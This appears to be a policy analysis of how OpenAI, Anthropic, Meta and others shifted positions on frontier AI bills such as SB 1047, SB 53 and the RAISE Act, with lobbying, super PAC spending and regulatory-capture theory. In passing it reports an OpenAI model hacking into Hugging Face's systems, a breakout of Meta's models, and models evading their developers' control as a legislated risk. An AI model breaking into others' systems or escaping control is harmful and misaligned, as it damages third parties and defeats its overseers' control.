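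In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had advocated in California for requiring developers to give "prompt written notice to affected parties" when a model breaks into those parties' protected systems. He did not say that developers should also have to tell the state or the public, though he supported federal reporting requirements for other serious incidents. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face about the hack once OpenAI had traced it, but California might still have learned about it from the news.

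The request came ten days before the legislative session ended. The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law.

### The endorsements of September 9

Lehane's September post was OpenAI's broadest statement on regulation since Altman's testimony. Eighteen months earlier, Lehane had proposed a voluntary system, but he now called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough given the prospect of AI speeding up its own development.

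Lehane wanted common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules for reporting incidents and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. He also wanted governments to agree on when AI development should slow or stop. He wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". He did not revive Altman's proposal for licenses.

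He also said the rules should apply only to the handful of well-funded laboratories building the most capable models, and should not be used to restrict models whose weights anyone can download. He told Congress to act before it adjourned and said OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". But he didn't endorse a particular federal bill.

The post was more specific about California, where Lehane endorsed four bills. SB 813 and AB 1405 are the two bills on independent assessors and auditors. OpenAI had already supported the third, SB 1119, in August. The fourth, AB 1864, would require makers of synthetic genes, and of the machines that produce them, to follow federal screening standards.

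All four bills had already passed the legislature, so the September 9 endorsements couldn't have won over any legislators. At most, they made it easier for Newsom to sign the bills, and he signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day of the post. OpenAI had had more than 18 months to endorse SB 813.

OpenAI did take one position earlier in the process. Lehane wrote that it had supported independent audits in a frontier safety bill that Massachusetts legislators were still considering, which was more useful to the bill's supporters than an endorsement after the vote. But he repeated that OpenAI would prefer technical assessments to be required by the federal government, which could set consistent standards for assessors and protect highly sensitive information. Kwon had made a similar argument about federal expertise in 2024.

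### The plans for after the midterms

OpenAI prepared another set of proposals for the weeks after the November 3 congressional elections. Two days before the vote, *Behind the Curtain* reported that the company would push for mandatory safeguards on the most powerful systems (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Lehane called these safeguards "speed limits" and said that people "should always remain in control of this technology". OpenAI planned to campaign more aggressively in Congress, starting in the session before new members take their seats on January 3.

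The plans also included state legislation to give communities a say in how companies build data centers, which OpenAI wanted to rename "AI compute campuses". Some of the proposals were new and others repackaged. VandeHei and Allen didn't report how fast a speed limit would let AI develop, who would set it or how anyone would measure it, so it's hard to compare the idea with a bill.

In November, OpenAI faced more pressure from California than from Washington. The state's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face hack, and two days later Newsom released his recommendations. They partly overlapped with OpenAI's August request, including on scrutiny of models before release, but the proposed shutdown power and cap on recursive self-improvement went well beyond it.

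Congress had passed no frontier AI law by December 4. The SAFE AI Act was the proposal closest to a speed limit, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. No vote was expected until 2027, so Congress was likely to miss the deadline Lehane had set in September.

### Is "reversal" the right word?

OpenAI reversed its stated position on state laws regulating frontier models. In 2024, Kwon argued that states shouldn't regulate these models at all. In 2026, Lehane wrote that until Congress acts, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar".

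OpenAI has also reversed itself twice on federal rules. Altman asked for compulsory licensing in 2023, Lehane proposed voluntary testing in 2025, and Lehane called for mandatory regulation in 2026. News coverage has focused more on SB 53, but the federal reversals are easier to prove because OpenAI's executives stated each position publicly.

OpenAI went from seeking an exemption from California's frontier rules to supporting SB 53 and asking for more regulation. That is a large change, but "reversal" is too strong a word for its position on SB 53 itself, because the August 2025 letter doesn't take a position on the bill. It is reasonable to infer from the letter that OpenAI opposed SB 53, but this should be presented as an inference.

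OpenAI's statements in June and September 2026 don't withdraw its opposition to SB 1047, but they include measures the bill would have required, such as outside audits and duties that begin before a model's release. Kwon never said what he thought of those requirements, so his letter doesn't show whether OpenAI has changed its mind about them or only about who should impose them.

OpenAI described a smaller change in its position than the headlines did. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four California bills in the past and was supporting them after "reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities". He didn't say which bills he meant, and declining to endorse a bill is not the same as opposing it.

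| Date | Measure | OpenAI's stated position | Stage at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 (reported June 2023) | EU AI Act | General-purpose models should not count as high-risk in themselves | Draft |
| May 16, 2023 | Federal licensing of the most capable models | Proposed it, with independent audits | Testimony, not a bill |
| August 21, 2024 | SB 1047 (California) | Opposed | Passed by the Senate; a week before the Assembly vote |
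| March 2025 | Preemption of state AI laws | Requested it, with voluntary federal testing | Memo to the White House; two months before the House passed a moratorium |
| August 11, 2025 | California's frontier rules (SB 53 not named) | Federal or EU commitments should count as compliance | SB 53 pending in the Assembly |
| December 8, 2025 | Copyright disclosure (California) | Opposed | Legislative hearing |
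| By April 17, 2026 | SB 3444 (Illinois) | Supported | In committee |
| June 3, 2026 | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Supported | Already signed |
| June 3, 2026 | SB 315 (Illinois) | Supported | Not yet signed |
| June 3, 2026 | Preemption of state frontier safety laws | Supported once a comprehensive federal framework exists | No federal frontier law |
| August 21, 2026 | SB 53 | Asked California to strengthen it | In force since January |
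| August 28, 2026 | SB 1119 (California) | Supported | Three days before the session ended |
| September 9, 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Endorsed | Passed by the legislature; signed the same day |
| September 9, 2026 | SB 1119 and AB 1864 (California) | Endorsed | Passed by the legislature; SB 1119 signed the next day |
| September 9, 2026 | Independent audits (Massachusetts) | Supported | Under consideration |
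| September 9, 2026 | Mandatory national safety rules | Called for them without endorsing a bill | Several proposals in Congress, none passed |
| November 1, 2026 | Federal "speed limits" for AI | Planned to propose them | Eight days before Congress returned |

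## How did the other companies' positions change, and where did the industry's money go?

Anthropic's position changed much less than OpenAI's. It opposed SB 1047 as first written, came close to supporting the amended version, and endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. Since 2024 it has also argued that governments should have little power over a developer until a disaster is imminent, and a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026 showed how far Anthropic would go in limiting that power. Meta and the investor Andreessen Horowitz never advocated frontier laws. In the 2026 elections, people in the industry funded campaigns on both sides, including one against the sponsor of a law that OpenAI had endorsed.

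### Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the California Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it did not support SB 1047 as written but would if legislators adopted all the amendments it proposed. It agreed with the bill's supporters that future models might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act destructively on their own, and it did not think companies had enough incentive to prevent this. It also agreed that developers should have to publish a safety plan.

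Anthropic's main objection was that the state could sue a company over the quality of its plan before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew what a good plan looked like. Its own policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch had uncovered many ambiguities. A new state agency with no experience of building frontier models might therefore require measures that didn't work.

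Anthropic wanted the state to punish companies for failing to publish or follow a plan, or for lying about it. Otherwise, the state would step in before any harm occurred only if a catastrophe was imminent. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a developer has a duty to try to prevent misuse because it can train a model to refuse. A laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack, so a court wouldn't blame it.

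Some of the other amendments would simply have eased the requirements on developers. Anthropic asked to extend the deadline for reporting a safety incident from 72 hours to 15 days, and to drop the whistleblower rules for contractors and the requirement that cloud providers check their customers.

The committee accepted many of these changes. On August 21, the day OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal (Anthropic, 2024). He wrote that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain. Legislators had removed the new agency and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Amodei still worried that another agency could set binding requirements for auditors, and that the attorney general could sue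 to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred.

Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill, so the letter falls short of an endorsement. It isn't a reversal either, because the bill had changed in the four weeks between the two letters. Amodei differed most clearly from OpenAI on who should regulate. He accepted that the federal government might in theory handle national security risks best, but he doubted, correctly so far, that Congress would act in time.

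### Why SB 53 was easier to endorse

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, five days before the state Senate gave it final approval. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it thought had plagued SB 1047. By then the bill contained much of what Anthropic had asked for a year earlier.

| Anthropic's request on SB 1047, July 2024 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
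|---|---|
| Companies decide what goes into their safety plans | Companies must cover ten topics but set their own risk thresholds |
| Early enforcement mainly for failing to publish or follow a plan, or for lying about it | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
| No new regulator | Existing state offices receive reports and enforce the act |
| 15 days to report incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
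| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Contractors not covered |
| Liability when a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | No such rule |

Anthropic therefore didn't have to change its mind much to support the act. The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic shaped the act, since Newsom's expert group had also recommended disclosure and other companies had lobbied for a lighter bill.

The missing liability rule matters because, in his August 2024 letter, Amodei warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He wanted "harder incentives", such as liability or insurance rules. SB 53 still allows weak plans. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it asked for a better way to decide which models the law covers, more detail about companies' tests, and a power for regulators to update the rules,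 but it didn't ask for liability.

Anthropic was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act, which had much larger fines when legislators passed it in June 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on X that the company had no official position, but that he found the bill too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies. The version Governor Hochul signed was much closer to SB 53.

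### Against the Illinois liability shield

In April 2026 Anthropic opposed SB 3444, the liability shield that OpenAI backed in Illinois, as too lenient on developers. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", Munis reported. This fits the company's 2024 letters, which presented liability as the main incentive for developers to be careful.

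Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. It would also have made them liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. So Anthropic was willing to accept lawsuits over a present-day harm, at least in a bill it preferred to OpenAI's.

Anthropic probably had little to lose by opposing SB 3444. The last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) is the bill's assignment to a panel on AI and social media on February 18, two months before Anthropic spoke against it. Experts had also told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass.

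### The draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published the Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for federal law. It then turned the proposal into a draft bill and circulated it privately in Congress. Politico published the draft on October 16. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the draft was genuine and called its contents "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

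The part that drew the most criticism was the procedure for blocking a dangerous model:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. A developer may pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill must tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
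3. If Commerce wants to stop the model, it must petition a federal court and make its own detailed case.
4. The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and must consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. SB 53 uses much the same thresholds, but mainly to determine what companies must assess and report, whereas Anthropic's draft would use them to determine whether the government could stop a model. The damage to Hugging Face in July was far below either figure, so Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that much worse harm was imminent before it could block OpenAI's research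 model.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. That would have displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, handled preemption in a similar way at the time. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that Anthropic's draft went further by also stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. A month later, Newsom proposed that California have the power to suspend models for that reason.

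Most critics of the draft came from groups that usually agree with Anthropic about the danger. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it alone. He also thought the draft would probably make court orders against frontier developers harder to get than they are now. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. He expected them to compete by offering developers the least troublesome audits at the lowest price.

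Hashim's strongest objection was that the draft could not adapt. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and states would have lost the power to fill the gap, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. But he thought the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research were better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

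Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics the weekend after the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted his reply with hostile commentary. Cimino said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that Amodei's ideas about pacing AI development, published in September, were too new to put into legal language. He said the company had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" (also reported by Stanciuc) and promised to rewrite it. The new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

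Cimino conceded less about the court test. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but the bar should not be so high that the power was never used. He compared the procedure to emergency orders over workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards do ordinary amounts of damage, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. Mowshowitz added that a workplace regulator can get a temporary order without notifying the employer. Cimino's comparison therefore supports a faster procedure than the one in the draft.

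Anthropic had a reason to fear abuse. In 2026 the federal government used an export control directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, who wants a stronger power to block models, called officials' use of the directive terrible and ad hoc. Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, the draft would not have protected Anthropic from another such order, and it would have made the new, more transparent route harder to use than export controls.

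The draft seems less of a reversal when compared with the 2024 letters. Anthropic had asked California to allow early enforcement against little besides "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety", and Amodei had said that the attorney general's power to seek court orders in advance could lead to overreach. The draft applied the same idea to the federal government. The company was less consistent about adapting the rules over time. In August 2024 Amodei wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", and in 2025 Anthropic said that regulators should be able to update the rules as technology developed. Its draft, written two years after Amodei's letter, would not have given them that power.

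On December 1, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's latest proposals for Congress had met with "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Andreessen Horowitz

Other companies faced the same bills and the same advances in AI as OpenAI. If one of them did not change its position, those events alone can't explain why OpenAI did.

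Andreessen Horowitz has been the most consistent opponent of frontier AI regulation. It builds no frontier models but invests in companies that build or use them. In August 2024 it told Senator Scott Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder investment, weaken American leadership and create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). When legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anjney Midha, one of the firm's partners, called it a stupid bill that would only hurt the United States. After Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, who runs the firm's government affairs, acknowledged that the law had some thoughtful provisions but objected to states leading on AI, as OpenAI's Jason Kwon had a year earlier. OpenAI later dropped that objection to state frontier laws, but Andreessen Horowitz did not.

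Meta has tolerated a light law but has not campaigned for a strict one. It also wrote to Wiener, arguing that SB 1047 would make California unfavorable to AI development and deployment, according to a Reuters report republished by ThePrint. But after Newsom signed SB 53, a Meta spokesperson called it a positive step. Meta was the only one of these model developers to refuse the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models outright. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

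Google raised concerns about SB 1047 in its own letter. It signed the European code a few weeks after publication, while warning that the code and the act could slow AI in Europe. Signing the voluntary code was a small concession and doesn't amount to a reversal on state laws. Microsoft also signed the code, but its public record on the three American bills is too thin to show whether its position changed.

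xAI's record is that of its founder, Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter. In August 2024, unlike the heads of most competing companies, he wrote that California should probably pass SB 1047, though he said it was a tough call. A year later, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the European code and criticized other parts as harmful to innovation. This is compatible with Musk's support for SB 1047, since the parts xAI rejected deal with transparency and copyright.

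| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | EU code of practice, 2025 | Change on frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opposed, then cautiously favorable after amendments | Endorsed before the final vote | Signed | Small; mostly followed changes in the bills |
| Google | Raised concerns | Not listed as an opponent | Signed, with criticism | No clear reversal |
| Meta | Raised concerns | Called it a positive step after signing | Refused | Softer tone on a weaker law |
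| Microsoft | No clear public position | Not listed as an opponent | Signed | Cannot be established |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Not listed as an opponent | Signed the safety chapter only | No clear reversal |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticized after signing | Doesn't apply to investors | None |

Meta is the most useful comparison for OpenAI because it disclosed a breakout of its models similar to OpenAI's in the summer of 2026. Yet The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major lab to ask for a stricter SB 53, so alarm at such an incident was evidently not enough to make every company ask for more regulation. Andreessen Horowitz is a weaker comparison because it had no models of its own to lose control of.

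### What lobbying reports reveal

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Meta reported a total of about $26 million for 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million, up from roughly $1.8 million and $0.7 million in 2024. There are no full-year totals for 2026 yet because reports for the last quarter aren't due until January 20, 2027.

These sums are only a rough guide to the fight over frontier laws. Meta lobbies on privacy, children's safety, advertising and much else, and the reports list the subjects but not the amount spent on each. Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled in the year it endorsed SB 53, but the federal reports don't show whether the money went toward stricter rules, weaker ones, or government contracts. The reports also leave out lobbying in Sacramento, Albany and Springfield, where legislators passed the frontier laws.

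### Trade groups that objected on their members' behalf

Companies can also oppose a bill through trade groups, without signing anything themselves. TechNet, whose members include Google and OpenAI, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, but the Assembly committee listed neither company as an opponent. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, likewise opposed AB 1064, the vetoed chatbot bill.

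The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 the day after the OpenAI and Anthropic letters. It said that government had a role in reducing AI's risks, but that the bill was premature and duplicated federal work. The letter is poor evidence of what any AI company wanted, because the Chamber represents businesses of every kind.

Members don't always share their trade group's position, but lobbying through one is convenient for a company that wants a weaker bill and a good reputation. OpenAI now says it has supported SB 53, but a full account of its position would include what it told TechNet about the bill.

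### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main early backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million that year with his wife, Anna. The network supports one national set of rules instead of differing state laws. It was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024 to oppose hostile candidates and support friendly ones in both parties.

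Public First started a few months later to counter it, and says it supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave at least $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the network, on the condition that none of it went to elections.

The distinction between a company's money and its executives' money matters for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Brockman spent his own fortune, so his donation doesn't show that OpenAI's board or staff agreed with him. Amodei's $1 million was also his own. Anthropic's much larger gift came from the company, but on the condition that it pay for advocacy rather than campaigns. The gift could still help campaigns indirectly. If it covers a nonprofit's advertising about AI policy, the nonprofit can save its unrestricted donations for campaigns.

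By early 2026, Meta itself had committed about $65 million to super PACs that work on state elections, including one in California. Because this was company money, it clearly represents Meta's position.

### The race against Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future named Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, the New York Assembly member who had introduced the RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for an open seat in Congress. Governor Hochul had not yet decided what to do with his bill, so by targeting him the group also warned other legislators that they might face similar opposition if they sponsored such a bill. Hochul signed the act a month later, after securing a rewrite. The threat may have strengthened the industry's position in those negotiations, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

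Sledge found in federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries in 2026, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. About 42% of the money went to that one race. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

Bores's defeat was the industry's most visible success, but it is hard to say how much the money contributed. The $21.3 million includes spending by his own wealthy supporters, and the attacks also drew attention to his cause. He said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He had an obvious reason to say this after losing, but the networks' later behavior gives his claim some support.

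### Caution, then losses in November

After the primaries, the AI groups cut back their spending. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. Sledge calculated that just 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and the biggest network had concentrated on safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Public Citizen campaigns against this kind of spending, so Claypool isn't neutral, but there are few better explanations for why a group would still hold that much cash the week before an election.

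The groups did badly where they took risks. Their biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina, and so did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

The midterm results show that AI money could not reliably win seats, but they don't show that the public voted for frontier laws. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so many Republicans would have lost no matter who supported them. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of the Democrats' success to anger over data centers, but a voter who objects to a nearby data center may have no opinion about incident reports or the risk of losing control of a model.

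Some published totals combine AI and cryptocurrency spending. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the two industries together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. A week later, White (2026) reported in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto groups, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Crypto groups lost $58.6 million in three competitive races, so the combined record is mostly crypto's.

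The $80 million is also well above the roughly $58 million total of Sledge's figures for the primaries and for Leading the Future's general election spending. AI groups may have spent heavily in the last days of the campaign, or White may have counted more groups.

Win rates are an even worse measure. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%, but White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future prefers safe seats, which would inflate its win rate in the same way.

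### Where money and statements conflict

Andreessen Horowitz's spending is consistent with its public position. It has opposed state laws on frontier AI since 2024 and has helped fund a campaign against a legislator who wrote one.

Brockman's political spending conflicts with OpenAI's statements. OpenAI endorsed the RAISE Act on June 3, 2026. In that month's New York election, a super PAC that Brockman, OpenAI's president, had helped fund tried to defeat Bores, who wrote the act. Both the endorsement and the spending can be sincere if Brockman disagrees with his company, or if he likes the act as rewritten but doesn't want Bores in Congress. Still, a legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next frontier AI bill would have good reason to take the super PAC more seriously than the endorsement.

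Meta called SB 53 a positive step while preparing to spend millions on California elections in support of candidates who favor lighter regulation of AI. A company can accept one modest law and try to prevent stricter ones without being hypocritical, but the spending makes Meta's praise for SB 53 weak evidence that it would accept anything stronger.

Anthropic's spending and statements are broadly consistent but differ on the details. It funded an organization that argues for tighter regulation, and in the same year gave Congress a draft that many supporters of tighter regulation considered worse than the bill Congress already had. Bores was among those who criticized the draft on X.

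## Do the reversals show regulatory capture?

The AI companies' changes of position are compatible with regulatory capture but don't prove it. The state laws spare small companies most of the cost, so they fit poorly with the most popular version of the theory, in which large AI companies frighten legislators into passing rules that shut out smaller rivals. There is better evidence that companies worked to keep the rules weak, which economists also count as capture if it succeeds and leaves the public worse off.

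### What counts as capture?

The theory comes mostly from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them and benefit most from it. An essay in ProMarket, an online publication about competition and regulation, lists the words "as a rule" first among his article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman made the more moderate claim that even rules that improve health or safety can weaken competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). For example, large drug companies can afford the tests that regulators require more easily than small innovators can, and the cost of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

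Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a company can profit even from a rule that raises its own costs. To take an invented example, suppose a safety rule adds $1 to a large company's cost per subscription and $3 to its smaller rivals'. The rivals sell less, and the price customers pay rises by $2. The large company then makes $1 more on each subscription, and its rivals make $1 less. Salop and Scheffman noted that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant company. They proposed three tests for such conduct: whether the dominant company profits, whether its competitors suffer, and whether consumers lose.

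Sincere and self-interested groups can want the same rule. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle gave the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because their competitors have to close. When Yandle reviewed costly federal regulations as a government economist in the 1970s, he found that some of the industries bearing the cost were afraid he would get rid of the regulations. In AI policy, the Baptists would be people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be companies that expect to profit from the rules, though such a company can also employ people who fear a catastrophe.

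Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warned that people diagnose capture too readily. Their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires regulation to turn away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A rule that costs small companies more isn't enough to show capture, because a rule written purely for safety could have the same effect. A revealing remark isn't enough either. Scholars have often cited as evidence of capture an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to fight the new federal railroad commission, which he expected to adopt the railroads' point of view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter only records one interested party's prediction.

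A claim of capture in AI policy therefore needs evidence that companies influenced a rule, that they gained from it, and that the public lost. The public's loss is the hardest to establish, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could infer the public interest from the laws that elected officials have passed, and check whether policy departs from those laws' purpose. This test works for an agency that neglects its duties, but it is less useful for SB 53, because the companies were lobbying over the law itself.

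### How companies influence AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

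| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Funding of and partnerships with academics | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Status: deference to technical experts and well-known executives | 7 |
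| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Information overload: sending more material than officials can assess | 1 |

Most of the experts worried that companies would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two were doubtful. One said that developers weren't seeking regulatory barriers to competition yet because their products weren't commercially successful. An economist said that such barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The argument about commercial success has weakened since, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public by the autumn of 2026.

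A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, because this saves them new spending and forces competitors to adopt the same practices. Another expert said that the companies' voluntary commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. The staffer's explanation best fits SB 53. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023, and SB 53 later made a published safety framework its central requirement.

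Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The researchers found them partly through referrals, so the sample may not be representative. The interviews also ended around the time Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, so the study can't show whether companies captured any later law. But the experts mainly predicted that companies would push for weaker rules, and most of the lobbying over SB 1047 fits that prediction well.

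*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for 27 patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and found 249 cases. The most common kinds were arguments that regulation is unnecessary or stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of existing law. These are cases that journalists chose to report, and an argument that fits a pattern of capture may not have changed any rule.

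*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of equal length. Trade associations also cited more sources than individual businesses, and the ratio was highest for legal sources, which may mean that companies leave the formal argument to their associations.

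Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies achieve information capture. That agrees with the interviews, in which only one expert mentioned information overload. But written comments are the most visible way to influence an agency, and the experts were much more worried about private meetings and about who decides what officials discuss. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that policymakers who know they don't understand AI ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the dominant companies.

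### Who would pay $20 million a year?

Suppose the duties SB 53 places on large developers cost each of them $20 million a year. This figure is invented to illustrate how the burden depends on a company's size and the law's revenue threshold.

| Company's annual revenue | Share of revenue under SB 53 | Share if there were no revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
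| $100 million | Almost nothing | 20% |

SB 53 is hardest on the company with $600 million in revenue. If its profit margin is 10%, compliance costs a third of its profit. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million has a new cost of about 4% of revenue the following year. The company with $100 million in revenue pays only for a short transparency report, and only if it trains a frontier model. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates together, so a large company can't avoid the duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

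The largest company wouldn't need to take much business from its rivals to gain more than the law costs it. If half of every extra dollar of sales is profit, it recovers its $20 million by winning $40 million in sales, which is 0.2% of its own revenue but almost 7% of revenue for the company with $600 million. If the largest company already does everything the law requires, it has almost nothing to recover.

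So a large lab could gain from SB 53, but only at the expense of the few mid-sized companies that can afford to train a frontier model. The law is a minor obstacle for them because a billion-dollar training run costs 50 times as much as a year of compliance in this example. The cost of training therefore keeps out far more competitors than SB 53 does. A safety report costs the same however many customers a company has, so it would help the largest company mainly by driving a rival out of the market or discouraging one from entering.

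Compulsory licenses would hurt start-ups much more than established companies, unless the law exempted start-ups. A start-up that spends $10 million a month would spend $60 million while it waited six months for permission to release its first model. An established company could keep selling its existing models while it waited.

A ban on open, downloadable models would do the most damage to competition. Companies that release such models would lose their product, and start-ups and researchers who build on them would have to pay a closed developer or train their own models. Closed developers would gain customers without having to improve their models.

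Sam Altman's 2023 proposal to license the most capable models therefore fits the popular theory best. OpenAI did not revive it in 2026, when Chris Lehane said frontier rules shouldn't be used to restrict downloadable models. None of the three state laws requires a license or bans open models.

### The case for capture

The best evidence for capture is that the leading labs have supported rules they already meet, much as the former congressional staffer described. Anthropic, for example, said it already met the requirements of SB 53, which contains most of what the company had asked for in 2024.

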